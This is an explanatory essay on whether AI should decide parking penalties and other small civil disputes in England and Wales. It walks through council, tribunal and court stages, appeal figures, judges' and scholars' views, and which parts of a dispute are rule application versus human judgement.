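# Should AI decide parking fines and other small civil disputes, and which cases need a human judge?

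## How a parking fine is decided now, and where a machine could take over

Councils, tribunals and county courts in England and Wales settle a very large number of small civil disputes each year, over parking penalties, unpaid road charges and debts of a few hundred pounds. The sum at issue is often less than a lawyer would charge to consider the case properly. In 2026 senior judges in Britain said that artificial intelligence could decide simple disputes such as parking cases, while critics said that even a small case deserves a human judge. Most parking fines currently never reach a judge, and computers already do some of the work.

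### Three penalties with one name

"Parking fine" can mean three things. The main one here is the penalty charge notice, a civil penalty that a council or other public authority issues for a parking or minor traffic contravention. It is not a criminal conviction. *The Civil Enforcement of Road Traffic Contraventions* (2022), the general regulations for England, bars criminal proceedings for parking contraventions unless the driver stopped on or near a pedestrian crossing.

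A private parking charge comes from the company that runs a car park, such as one at a supermarket. The company argues that the driver accepted a contract by parking under its signs. If the driver refuses to pay, the company has to sue in the county court. Many operators call their demand a "parking charge notice", which has the same initials as the council's document, so people often confuse the two.

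The police and the courts handle criminal traffic fines, such as those for speeding. A driver who gets a fixed penalty notice can pay it to avoid prosecution or dispute it before magistrates, who can convict.

So letting AI decide parking fines could mean replacing a council officer, a tribunal's lawyer, a county court judge or a magistrate, depending on the type of penalty. Council notices have the most stages and the best published figures.

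### Detection, issue and the discount

In an invented but ordinary case, a driver parks in a council bay on the street and pays for an hour by phone. She doesn't notice that the app still has her previous car's registration number. A civil enforcement officer (the modern traffic warden) checks her plate, finds no payment for it and puts a penalty charge notice on the windscreen.

Under the general regulations, a council may impose a parking penalty only on the basis of what an officer observed or a record from an "approved device", a camera system of a type that the Secretary of State has certified. On an ordinary street, the officer must also put the notice on the car or hand it to the driver. The council can post a notice on camera evidence alone if the car was off the road or in one of a few listed places, such as a bus stop, a red route or the marked stretch outside a school. For bus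 lanes and banned turns outside London, a camera record is the only evidence the regulations allow.

How much machines have taken over detection therefore depends on the type of contravention. Hillingdon Council's *Parking Annual Report 2025/26* describes a new car with a number-plate recognition camera, which lets the council check residents' permit areas more quickly. On an ordinary residential street, an officer still has to serve the notice at the vehicle. A council can enforce a bus lane by camera without an officer present, but cameras also make mistakes.

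To issue a penalty, an officer needs only "reason to believe" that one is payable. Some parts of this test are arithmetic. For example, a car that outstays its paid time in a bay gets ten minutes' grace, and a penalty can be issued only after that. The vehicle's owner normally has to pay, even if someone else was driving.

The owner can then pay at a discount, usually half, within 14 days of service, or 21 days for a camera notice sent by post. Payment closes the case without any further decision, and most cases end this way. Dover District Council issued 11,425 notices in 2025–26 and recorded 7,944 of them, about 70%, as paid. The officer's few minutes at the kerb may be the only human judgement a paid notice receives. Payment doesn't prove that the notice was correct, since an owner may reasonably pay half the penalty to avoid writing letters.

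### Representations to the council

The driver in the example writes to the council to object. A council has to consider an early objection, made when it has only left a notice on the windscreen. If it refuses and she still hasn't paid, it sends her a formal notice as the vehicle's owner. She then has 28 days to make representations, the written objection the law requires before any appeal.

The *Civil Enforcement of Road Traffic Contraventions (Representations and Appeals) (England) Regulations 2022* give nine grounds on which she can object. An official or a program could check several of them against records, such as that she had sold the car, that she had already paid the penalty, or that the council charged the wrong amount. Others take more work to check, such as that the contravention did not occur or that the traffic order behind the sign is invalid.

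She can also argue, whether or not any ground applies, that there are "compelling reasons" to cancel the fine in her particular circumstances. The regulations do not define "compelling". Her case probably belongs under this heading, because there was no payment for the car in the bay, so the contravention happened, but her bank statement shows that she paid the council for the hour.

In practice, an officer in the parking department reads the letter and answers it. The regulation doesn't name a particular officer, but requires the council as a body to "consider the representations and any supporting evidence" and send a decision within 56 days. If the council misses the deadline, the law treats it as having accepted the objection, and it must cancel the notice and refund any payment. One outcome, always in the motorist's favour, therefore already takes effect without anyone considering the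 case.

Very little is public about how councils use this power. Dover District Council, when asked for its figures for the year to 29 June 2026, replied that it had issued 12,895 notices and cancelled 430 after informal challenges. It held no figure for formal representations received or accepted. Other councils may keep better records, but a council that does not count its refusals would struggle to show that software refuses more fairly than its staff do.

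### Appeal to an adjudicator

If the council rejects the driver's representations, she has 28 days to appeal to an adjudicator, who is an independent lawyer. London has its own tribunal for parking and traffic appeals. Wales and the rest of England use the Traffic Penalty Tribunal, which has a chief adjudicator and 21 part-time adjudicators.

The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026) describes an appeal process that is already heavily computerised, except for the decision. Nearly 95% of appellants conduct the whole appeal online. If neither side asks for a hearing, the case goes automatically to an adjudicator, who decides it on the documents. Adjudicators decided 13,232 cases this way during the year and held 3,297 hearings by telephone or video. Either way, the adjudicator, who is a lawyer, finds the facts and writes full reasons.

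An adjudicator who finds that one of the nine grounds applies must allow the appeal. Caroline Hamilton, the chief adjudicator, writes in the report that adjudicators have no discretion and cannot take mitigating circumstances into account. This slightly overstates the limits in the appeals regulations, which allow an adjudicator who has to refuse an appeal to recommend that the council cancel the notice if there are compelling reasons. The council must reconsider but need not agree, and the motorist cannot appeal against its decision.

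The driver with the wrong plate would probably lose her appeal, though she might get a recommendation. According to London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025), London councils accepted 100 recommendations in 2024–25 and rejected 87. Another 90 took effect by default because the council did not reply within 35 days.

Chief Adjudicator Anthony Chan signed that London report in November 2025. On the same timetable, the 2025–26 figures would appear in November 2026. The other tribunal's figures are a year newer.

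| | London, 2024–25 | Rest of England, and Wales, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| All appeals decided | 43,193 | 21,514 |
| Allowed | 19,625 (45%) | 7,152 (33%) |
| Allowed because the authority did not contest | 11,105 | 4,831 |
| Refused | 23,569 | 10,029 |
| Parking appeals decided | 21,246 | 9,787 |
| Parking appeals allowed | 10,496 (49%) | 3,519 (36%) |

(Outside London the allowed and refused appeals fall short of the total, presumably because some cases end in a settlement or a direction to pay.)

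Press reports can be misleading about how often appeals succeed. The Independent gave a success rate of 49.4% for all London appeals, but that figure is for parking appeals only.

Few notices lead to these appeals. London Councils, the boroughs' joint body, reported 9,462,185 notices for parking, bus lanes and moving traffic in 2024–25 (Moran, 2025, *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*). London Tribunals registered 48,484 appeals in the same year, or about one for every 200 notices. In Dover the rate was far lower, with 11 appeals from nearly 13,000 notices.

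More than half of motorists' successful appeals in London, and two thirds elsewhere, succeeded because the authority stopped contesting them, after already rejecting the motorist's objection once. Some of these reversals are explained by new evidence. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal notes that appellants often produce proof of sale, medical evidence or a bank statement only at the appeal. Many London authorities give no reason for their reversals, and Chan's report recommends that they start. Without reasons, nobody can tell how many of the 11,105 refusals were wrong when they were made and how many were right on the evidence then available.

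Excluding uncontested cases, London motorists won about 27% of the appeals that adjudicators decided, and motorists elsewhere won about 19%. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so neither figure is an error rate for all notices. Still, contested cases seem less mechanical than the phrase "simple parking case" implies. In more than a quarter of the London cases, a lawyer looked at the evidence and disagreed with an authority that had seen the motorist's objection and still contested the appeal.

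### Registration of the debt and enforcement

If the driver loses or never replies, the council can issue a charge certificate, which adds a surcharge to the penalty. If she still does not pay, the council can register the sum as a debt at the Traffic Enforcement Centre, a part of the county court at Northampton that handles these debts in bulk. It can then send enforcement agents (bailiffs). The amount owed grows along the way. Each step follows a missed deadline, which a computer can detect as well as a clerk can, and nobody reconsiders whether the car was wrongly parked.

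A motorist can stop the process by declaring to the centre that, for instance, the council's notice never arrived or her representations went unanswered. The court then makes an order in her favour. London Tribunals explains that the court does this because she made a declaration, without assessing whether it is true. Probably no other court order in the present system involves so little judgment. The order does not cancel the penalty, and the case goes to an adjudicator, who decides whether the motorist has a right of appeal. Often she does not, and adjudicators outside London directed payment in 2,571 such cases in 2025–26.

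### Which software, and how much of the decision

"Letting AI decide" can mean using at least two very different technologies. One is a rule-based program, which applies conditions that people wrote in advance and always gives the same output for the same input. It suits much of the driver's case, because it can check whether there is a payment for the plate, whether the paid time ran out more than ten minutes ago, and whether the owner paid within 14 days. Anyone can trace which condition produced the result. But it handles the letter about the old registration number poorly, because it finds no payment for the plate and upholds the penalty unless somebody foresaw the mistake and wrote a condition for it.

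A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It could read her letter and bank statement, even though no programmer had foreseen either, and produce a summary, a recommendation or a complete decision with reasons. But no written rules determine its output, so two drivers who give the same excuse in different words might get different answers. The reasons it gives can also be well written but wrong.

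Tribunals have already met this last problem in motorists' submissions. London Tribunals reports an appeal in which five of the seven cases the appellant cited did not exist and the other two were irrelevant. The Road User Charging Adjudicators' *Annual report 2025-26*, from the separate London tribunal for the congestion charge and similar schemes, describes long, legalistic AI-written submissions full of irrelevant law. That tribunal's chief adjudicator has responded with a three-page limit. These motorists used whatever chatbot was to hand and did not check the result. A system that a tribunal had built and tested for the purpose might do better, but it could make the same kind of error.

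The other distinction is whether a person considers the case before the decision takes effect. A decision is machine-made if a program rejects the driver's representations and sends the refusal before anyone at the council has opened her letter. It is machine-assisted if an officer receives a machine's summary and a draft refusal, reads the letter and then decides. Either kind of software can be used in either way, so a simple program might refuse her outright while a language model only sorts the post.

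Whether a person or a machine decided a case depends on whether a person considered it. An officer who approves two hundred draft refusals in a morning may not have considered any of them. The driver has then formally had a human decision but may in effect have had a machine's, and she couldn't tell which from the letter she receives. The question for anyone designing or judging such a system is therefore which of these stages a council, a tribunal or a court may decide with no person considering the case, not simply whether AI should be involved.

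## The case for and against machine decisions in small disputes

The senior judges who favour machine decisions in small disputes differ over which disputes qualify and whether the parties must agree first.

### Who proposes what

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making. *Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that she gave traffic and parking disputes as examples of suitable cases. These examples don't make clear whom the AI would replace.

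In a speech in November 2026, Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, described two ways AI could decide cases, according to Hilborne (2026) in *Sales*. The parties might agree that AI should determine a particular class of dispute, or AI might decide first, with a human court able to review the result. He thought the second could suit regulatory, planning or welfare decisions and called low-value civil disputes "another obvious possible field of experimentation", but said serious criminal cases were "a very different matter". According to a Bulgarian account of the speech, *AI искове, AI съдия*, he accepted automated determination of low-value disputes, especially where the parties agree. If the translation is faithful, he sees agreement as a point in favour but not a strict requirement.

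Sir Geoffrey Vos has said the most on the subject, and he has changed his mind. His retirement as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, was due on 31 October 2026. Vos (2024), in *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?*, placed decisions on a spectrum from broadly mechanical ones, such as the amount of a pension or of personal injury damages, to ones such as whether to take a child from its parents. He thought people would become fairly relaxed about leaving the mechanical ones to machines.

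Six months later, in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) called his earlier claim that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives "perhaps too unequivocal", since some people might prefer a custody decision with the emotion taken out. But he now thought that a machine probably could not be the independent and impartial tribunal required by article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. He had previously been unsure whether article 6 covered machine decisions at all.

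Vos became more inclined to believe that people would accept machine judges, but less willing to let a state impose them. So (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes* that by February 2026 Vos was suggesting AI could become the preferred way to resolve such disputes. In August, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) told an audience in Sydney that the rule of law requires resistance to machine-made judicial decisions unless the parties have given fully informed consent. He also predicted that people will quite likely accept machines for small disputes at first instance, for economic reasons. This doesn't contradict his call for resistance, because he was describing what he expects rather than what he thinks is right.

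In September 2026 a lawyers' group in the CSU, the conservative party that governs Bavaria, made a similar proposal for minor traffic offences. In India a Supreme Court judge, Joymalya Bagchi, has suggested round-the-clock AI courts for divorces that both spouses want. The New Indian Express' *Round-the-clock justice* likens these courts to the algorithmic systems India has used for traffic fines.

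None of this is court policy in England and Wales. "We are not talking about AIs doing the judging," the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee in June 2026, according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). The senior judiciary has since published a position statement, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) summarises as saying that judges are adopting AI to support their decisions, not to replace them. Vos's successor, Sir Colin Birss, agrees, although he said in 2025 that he would not bet against AI one day deciding some cases better than a person, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Seven key insights*. But the position statement is about judges, so it does not stop a council's parking department from automating its replies to motorists.

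### Cost, delay and consistency

In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) gave a simple economic argument for machine decisions: an AI could assess personal injury damages from the published authorities in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. He said nobody could really tell him why AI should not make these assessments.

The argument for machine decisions is strongest where the realistic alternative is no decision at all, as when someone owed £300 gives up and never gets before a human judge. Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, recalls that poor access for people with small and moderate claims was the main weakness his 2016 review found in the civil courts. A lawyer cost too much in proportion to the sum, and claimants risked paying the other side's costs if they lost.

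Delay is a weaker argument for letting AI decide council parking penalties. Vos's two-year wait concerns injury claims, while councils already have a deadline for answering formal representations, and most appeals need no hearing. The argument is stronger for private parking charges, which go to the county court like other small claims.

The possible savings also vary by stage. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal has few adjudicators, nearly all part-time, so their pay cannot be a large expense by the standards of a court system. Councils probably spend more on reading and answering objections, though they publish too little to show how much. Any saving there would need careful accounting. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a review of AI in the justice system, which found that organisations measure operational efficiency but not whether the technology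 helps people deal with their legal problems. A council could cut the cost of each reply by sending faster and more discouraging refusals, and this would look like a success in its own figures.

Another argument for machine decisions is consistency. Two council officers can read the same excuse and reach opposite answers without either motorist finding out. Vos reported in 2024 that a speaker at a conference in Switzerland had said Chinese judges use AI partly so that comparable cases get comparable judgments. A rule-based program treats identical cases alike by design, but a language model may not. Vos said in Durham in 2025 that, in experiments in some jurisdictions, machines had given equally compelling reasons for opposite answers across a whole range of cases.

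Consistency also spreads mistakes. An officer who misunderstands the rules on loading bays makes errors only in the letters she handles, but a program that applies those rules incorrectly will get every such case wrong until somebody notices. A uniform error is easier to find and correct than many scattered ones, if somebody is looking for it.

Vos warns against holding AI to a standard that people do not meet, and the share of contested appeals that London authorities lose partly supports him. An imperfect machine could still improve on that record, but it would need to be tested on the same cases to show that it does.

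### The forecast of a flood of claims

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, expects machines in court because he thinks AI will produce more disputes than human judges can handle.

Briggs argues that lawyers' fees no longer keep many small claims out of court, because free or very cheap AI services can turn a rambling account of a grievance into a passable legal claim and give basic advice about it. AI drafts a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges take far longer just to read it. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more people, but the surplus vanished in the pandemic. Taxpayers are unlikely to fill the gap while the criminal courts have a worse backlog. Briggs thinks the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in a case that the trade union Unison brought against the Lord Chancellor rules out raising court fees to deter claims.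 He also doubts that judges' productivity will rise nearly enough if they use AI only for summaries, research and other peripheral work.

Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims* reports that Vos made a similar forecast in February 2026. Sales has said that the surge is already arriving. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that single claims to employment tribunals in April to June 2026 were 28% higher than a year before, and that about 70,000 remained open. That fits the forecast, but a change in employment law or a worse job market would also bring more claims, and employment judges describe the evidence that AI is making claims more complicated as anecdotal.

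Judges disagree about whether AI-written documents are harder to deal with. Carr says many of her colleagues find them shorter and easier to digest than what unrepresented people write alone. London's road user charging adjudicators report the opposite. Both may be right, since a chatbot may improve a submission that would have been ten confused pages but pad one that would have said only "I had already paid".

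Parking appeals are vulnerable to this kind of change because so few people appeal now. If free help with writing appeals raised London's rate from one per 200 notices to one per 100, its tribunal would receive about 95,000 appeals a year. It would need twice the capacity, even though most motorists would still pay without appealing.

Vos says that extra cases brought with AI improve access to justice, even if courts need new ways to process them. Some of the new appellants would be people who now pay half of a penalty they do not owe.

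There are also cheaper remedies than a machine judge. Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, thinks AI has changed the economics of litigation, and *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports a call for judges to respond with costs orders. These would be more suitable for commercial claimants than for motorists, because the threat of paying the council's costs would also deter motorists with good cases. The three-page limit that the road user charging tribunal adopted does less harm. Councils could also concede sooner, instead of waiting until the appeal to abandon so many cases.

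The forecast is plausible, and it gives courts a good reason to use machines for sorting and summarising. It supports letting machines decide cases only if we also assume that nobody will pay for more adjudicators. Briggs rightly treats their funding as a choice about public spending.

### Finality, empathy and the growth of the law

Vos supplied three reasons for caution in October 2025, in the same speech in which he asked why a machine should not assess damages.

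His first point was that judicial decisions are final. Once any appeal is over, a wrong decision usually stands, and Parliament will not change the law to undo a machine's routine mistake. He had argued at Durham that this finality separates judges from officials, whose decisions people can challenge in court.

The natural reply is to let a machine decide first and let people appeal to a human. Vos accepts that many people will then ask why a machine should not make the routine decisions. By this reasoning, a council could automate its answers to motorists as long as a human adjudicator still heard appeals.

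The argument from finality is too lenient towards the council. So few motorists appeal that the council's answer is, in practice, final for nearly everyone. It is also close to final in law on one point, because only the council can cancel a penalty for "compelling reasons". The driver with the wrong plate therefore has her one real chance of mercy at the council stage, which the argument would hand to a machine.

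Vos's next reason was that machines will arguably never fully mimic human emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* describes an article by the retired Supreme Court justice, who similarly argues that pure logic cannot replace a judge's impressions and moral response, which are part of the work. This objection carries less weight in many parking appeals. An adjudicator deciding whether a sign was visible needs careful observation and common sense more than empathy, and the law gives her no power to let someone off out of sympathy.

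Empathy matters more in the council's office, but a human official does not guarantee it. In 2024–25, London councils rejected nearly half of the adjudicators' recommendations that they answered, although in each case an independent lawyer had seen compelling reasons to cancel the penalty. This does not prove that software would be kinder, but anyone who defends human decisions on grounds of mercy should check how often councils show it now.

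His third reason is that a machine's decision reflects the state of its knowledge at a given moment. If machines made all the decisions, human thought would no longer develop the law, and people might lose the ability to check what the machines were doing. The concern about the law's development has limited force for small disputes because most of them don't change the law, but some raise new questions. For example, somebody had to decide how to treat the first driver who left an old registration number in a parking app, a problem that didn't exist when drivers displayed paper tickets. A system could send new kinds of cases to a person if it could recognise them.

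### "Simple" cases and two tiers of justice

Sourav, a critic of proposals to let machines decide simple cases, objects that "simple" is a human classification. This is a good point, because someone has to identify the simple cases before a machine can decide them, and that takes some of the judgement the machine was supposed to save.

Defenders can answer that courts already classify cases without reading them closely, as the county court does when it sends low-value claims down a shorter procedure. But the county court sorts claims largely by the sum at stake, and a small sum does not make a case easy. The wrong-plate case, for example, looks simple until somebody reads the driver's letter.

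A better answer is to let the motorist overrule the classification of her case as simple. A person would then look at it, without her having to prove first that it is not simple. The drawback is that chatbots would soon advise everyone to make this claim. The system would save money only if most people were content with the machine's answer, which would give whoever runs it a useful incentive to make decisions people accept.

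Sourav's other objection is that this would create two tiers of justice, with human judges for large disputes and machines for small ones. One reply is that the division would depend on the type of case, not the person's wealth, so the same machine would decide a banker's parking penalty and a cleaner's. Another is that the present system already has tiers, because people who can afford lawyers pursue claims that others abandon. Rose (2026) reports in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* that the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, worries about a different split, between City law firms at the cutting edge of AI and courts "stuck in the analogue age".

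These replies hold only if nobody can pay to avoid a machine decision. If a human decision were available for a fee, or after a wait of several months, people with money or time to spare would choose it, and those who needed the matter settled quickly would not. The tiers would then depend on wealth after all. The objection is therefore less a reason to rule out machine decisions than to require that the human route cost no more and take no longer than it would have without the machine.

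### Is there a right to a human judge?

Some critics would reject machine judges even if they were cheap, accurate and equally available to everyone. These critics believe people are entitled to have a human decide their case.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, takes the opposite view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that if expert readers find an AI's written judgments at least as persuasive as those written by people, we should be willing to accept it as a judge. He thinks the AI should be assessed by its results, and that how it reaches them matters no more than what goes on in a human judge's head.

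In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq finds no general justification for a right to have a human decide. He considers whether human decisions are more accurate across the population, whether they better serve a person's interest in taking part and being given reasons, whether a machine's decisions are too poorly reasoned or too little fitted to the individual, and whether machines harm third parties. Each worry is real in some settings, but he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision in every case.

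In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas replies to arguments like Volokh's. He thinks they focus too much on whether a decision conforms to the law and neglect how it is reached. A judge can explain the decision and answer for it, and has a reciprocal relation with the person judged because both live under the same law. Tasioulas does not claim that losing these features rules out machine judges everywhere, but the loss is a drawback that a comparison of error rates would leave out.

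Judges who defend human judging tend to stress accountability too. D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, says that a judgment is an exercise of public power by someone who has taken an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable through appeals, and that a language model has taken no oath. This is the first of his five tests for AI in court, as reported in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*.

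The central disagreement is whether a fair process has value when it does not change the result. In small disputes, it seems reasonable to give it some value, but not unlimited value. The argument also depends on how much of this process motorists get now. An adjudicator's reasoned decision is more or less what Tasioulas has in mind, but a council that drops a case on appeal without saying why offers very little of it. The value of a fair process is therefore a much stronger reason to keep adjudicators than to keep the council's present way of answering letters.

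Huq's alternative is difficult to apply because nobody can yet claim a well-calibrated machine decision about parking. Vos noted in August 2026 that in most countries no one has created the necessary specialised language models or tested them for reliability and bias. Volokh's argument also applies only if a machine first passes a test.

### The loss of judges' skills

In November, Sales spoke mainly about what happens to the people who are supposed to check the machines. Junior lawyers learn by doing dull work, such as reading fifty cases until they can sense which ones matter, or drafting a note and watching a senior colleague criticise it. If judges likewise stop researching, analysing and writing, he said, their critical faculties "will atrophy". A legal system could require a human check while removing the training that makes the check possible. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the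 next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes him as regarding this loss of skill as a greater long-term danger than the machine's mistakes. Briggs asks a similar question about a judge who only reviews drafts and never starts one.

Adjudicators learn what an ordinary case looks like by deciding simple disputes, even parking fines. An adjudicator who saw only the difficult cases the machine didn't decide would have less to compare them with, and might not notice when the machine had begun to treat ordinary excuses as suspicious.

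Sales suggests that some lawyers may have to train without AI, and that the profession may end up with a smaller "expert cadre" in whom it invests much more. A tribunal could do something similar at modest cost by giving adjudicators a random share of the ordinary cases to decide without AI. They would stay in practice, and the tribunal would have human decisions to compare with the machine's. This would meet the objection as long as the funding lasted, but a council or ministry looking for savings will be tempted to cut it.

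### Consent when the other party issued the fine

Consent seems to avoid many of these difficulties, because if both sides want a machine to decide, it is hard to see who could complain. Vos would require consent, and Sales points out that human rights law already recognises a voluntary and properly informed waiver of the right to a fair trial.

Consent looks straightforward in the commercial examples. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes of limited value that are argued on documents alone. The AI assesses the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it. Vos sees no objection in principle to competent commercial parties agreeing to this. Two building firms can negotiate the clause before any dispute arises, when neither knows which will be the claimant, and either can refuse the contract.

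The driver with the wrong plate, by contrast, did not negotiate with the council, and she learns of the arrangement only after she has received a penalty. The council chose to issue that penalty and will receive the money if she loses. It also has thousands of similar cases, so it can learn what kind of evidence the machine tends to accept, while she will probably have only one. If the council also bought the software, she is being asked to accept a decision-maker that her opponent selected.

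Vos imagines litigants choosing a decision in minutes, at little or no cost, over waiting months or years for a human judge. He offers this as a reason people will consent, but it is equally a reason to doubt how much their consent means. The state decides how many judges and adjudicators there are. If it lets the wait for them grow and then offers a machine as the alternative, people will accept, but their acceptance will mainly show that they dislike waiting.

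In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) told judges in Edinburgh that citizens should give up a human judicial decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent and after legislation that follows a careful debate. He also predicted that courts would at first use machines only by agreement, and that acceptance would then "rapidly become automatic". These two positions are hard to reconcile, because few people who accept something automatically, as they do a phone app's terms and conditions, are fully informed. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that in February 2026 his list of unanswered questions still included when a person should be able to consent at all.

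Consent in a parking case could still be meaningful under fairly strict conditions. The human route would have to be as quick and cheap as it was before the machine, and the penalty could not grow while the motorist waited for a human decision. Silence could not count as agreement, because many motorists never reply to anything the council sends. To be "fully informed", the motorist would have to know how often people in her position win before the machine and before an adjudicator, so somebody would have to collect and publish those figures. The choice should also be hers alone, because the right to a human judge exists to protect her from public power, and there is little reason to let the council veto how she uses it.

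A council could also show her the machine's answer first and let her accept it or go to a person. She would then know exactly what she was agreeing to, and the decision would in effect become an offer, like the discount for early payment. This would save less, because most people who lost would presumably go to a person next.

### The democratic question and what people accept

Briggs considers it a "democratic question" whether AI should replace judges, and in what kinds of case. He argues that because the public uses the courts and pays for them, it should choose who decides disputes and how much to spend on having people do it. Judges may join the discussion but should not settle it. He adds that courts must be completely open about how far AI is assisting or replacing judges, so that what happens in practice matches what people believe is happening.

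Individual consent and democratic approval are separate safeguards, and Vos wants both. Parliament could impose machine decisions on motorists who would each have refused them. Motorists could also accept machine decisions one at a time until the human tribunal had too little work to survive, even though no one had voted to close it. A vote also has a weakness that consent does not, because the many taxpayers who never contest a penalty would gain from a cheaper system, while the few who do would bear its mistakes.

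Briggs thinks the average taxpayer would be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a person to decide where liberty, home or children were at risk. He calls this a guess, formed in discussions ten years ago. The kettle dispute is also a doubtful guide to parking penalties. The sums may be similar, but the kettle's buyer and seller are private people with no connection to the robot, whereas a parking dispute involves a public authority using its powers.

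Vos offers similar evidence. He reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90% of them, "we are told", without human intervention. Users plainly accept this, but they chose to trade on the platform. He also recalls a school debate in which the prevailing view was that the public would never accept speed cameras, but it later did. However, a camera only detects the offence, and a driver who disputes it can still go before magistrates. Vos says that younger people do not share their elders' hostility to machine judges, but he cites no survey. Neither he nor Briggs cites polling that separates small disputes from serious ones, which they would need to support their prediction.

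Others expect people to resist machine decisions. Sumption writes that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human being. Botsford (2026) reports in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* that Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, calls AI in the courts a "public trust" issue. According to Legal Cheek, Daniel Cameron, a research director at the polling company Ipsos, said at the same event that the British public loves surveillance but is "really concerned that AI will replace human judgment and decisions". This general concern may not extend to small parking disputes.

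*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, provides more careful evidence from two experiments. Ordinary people read descriptions of legal proceedings and rated how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and how easy the decision was to interpret. People rated the human judge as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision they could understand. In some circumstances, a proceeding before an AI judge seemed no less fair than one before a human judge.

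The experimenters also found that the gap came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the person had been able to speak or whether the judge had understood her. If that holds for parking, much of the public's objection could fade once a machine had proved accurate, and people who stress empathy may overestimate how much the public values it. It would also follow that people would find the cheapest kind of refusal, an automated one with no hearing and a stock paragraph of reasons, the least fair.

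The participants in these experiments were reacting to somebody else's case on paper and had not lost any money, whereas Sumption's prediction is about people who lose. Vos noted at Durham that trust in a court is hard to measure because roughly half of the parties lose. The share is rather more than half in London's parking and traffic tribunal. A council or tribunal could test whether motorists would accept a machine by asking those who lost to it and those who lost to an adjudicator whether they thought they had been treated fairly, then comparing the answers.

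## Separating rule application from judgement

A parking dispute that looks simple can raise several kinds of question. A program can answer some of them from a database, but others need a person to weigh up what happened, and one may have no correct answer. Anyone deciding what to automate has to separate these questions first.

### Five questions about one loading bay

In a second invented case, an officer finds a small hatchback at 2:07pm in a bay reserved for loading and unloading between 8am and 6pm. The officer watches for five minutes, sees nobody carrying anything and issues a penalty charge notice. The driver objects that he was delivering a fridge to a second-floor flat and that a tree partly hid the sign. He adds that while he was upstairs, his sister rang to say their father had collapsed two streets away, so he ran there and didn't move the car until 4pm.

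The officer's photographs show the plate, the place and the time, so checking whether the car was in the bay only requires looking up the record. Deciding whether the restriction applied at 14:07 requires applying a rule. The council's traffic order set the hours in advance, so a program only has to compare 14:07 with those hours.

Deciding whether the sign was clear enough means applying a standard. Regulations from 1996 on making traffic orders require councils to put up signs that give drivers "adequate information", but they don't specify how much of a sign leaves may cover. Somebody has to judge from a photograph what a driver pulling in would have seen.

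Whether he was unloading is a standard too. Carrying a fridge upstairs surely counts, but it is less clear whether plugging it in or chatting to the customer afterwards does. Whether he had a fridge to deliver is a question of fact. Most fridges don't fit in a small hatchback, though a tabletop one would. Somebody has to decide whether to believe him, possibly without even a delivery note as evidence.

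The council has discretion over whether to let him off because of his father. The law allows it either to cancel the penalty or to insist on payment.

| Question | Kind | What settles it | Place in the English regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the car in the bay? | Record lookup | Photographs and the officer's log | "The alleged contravention did not occur" |
| Did the restriction apply at 14:07? | Rule | Hours in the traffic order | The same ground |
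| Was the sign adequate? | Standard | A judgement of what a driver could see | The same ground |
| Was he unloading? | Standard, plus a disputed fact | What he was doing, and whether he is believable | The same ground |
| Is there reason for leniency? | Discretion | The council's choice | "Compelling reasons", outside the nine grounds |

These answers depend on each other. If he was still moving the fridge at 14:07, there was no contravention and he doesn't need leniency. If he had finished and was already with his father, leniency may be his only option. So whether he is entitled to win or has to ask for a favour depends on a fairly fine judgement about when unloading ends.

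### What the grounds of appeal cover

The nine grounds in the *Civil Enforcement of Road Traffic Contraventions (Representations and Appeals) (England) Regulations 2022* don't line up neatly with these kinds of question. Four of them are mostly record lookups:

- the recipient did not own the vehicle at the time;
- the recipient is a hire firm whose customer signed a statement accepting liability;
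- the penalty was higher than the correct amount;
- somebody has already paid it.

Two grounds depend on facts that people may dispute. One is that somebody took the car without the owner's consent. The other is that nobody stopped the officer from serving the notice at the car, contrary to the council's stated reason for posting it. Two more are legal objections, that the traffic order is invalid or that the council broke a procedural requirement. The remaining ground, that the contravention did not occur, covers the first four rows of the table. A program that sorted objections by the box the motorist ticked would therefore group a misread number plate with a sign hidden by leaves.

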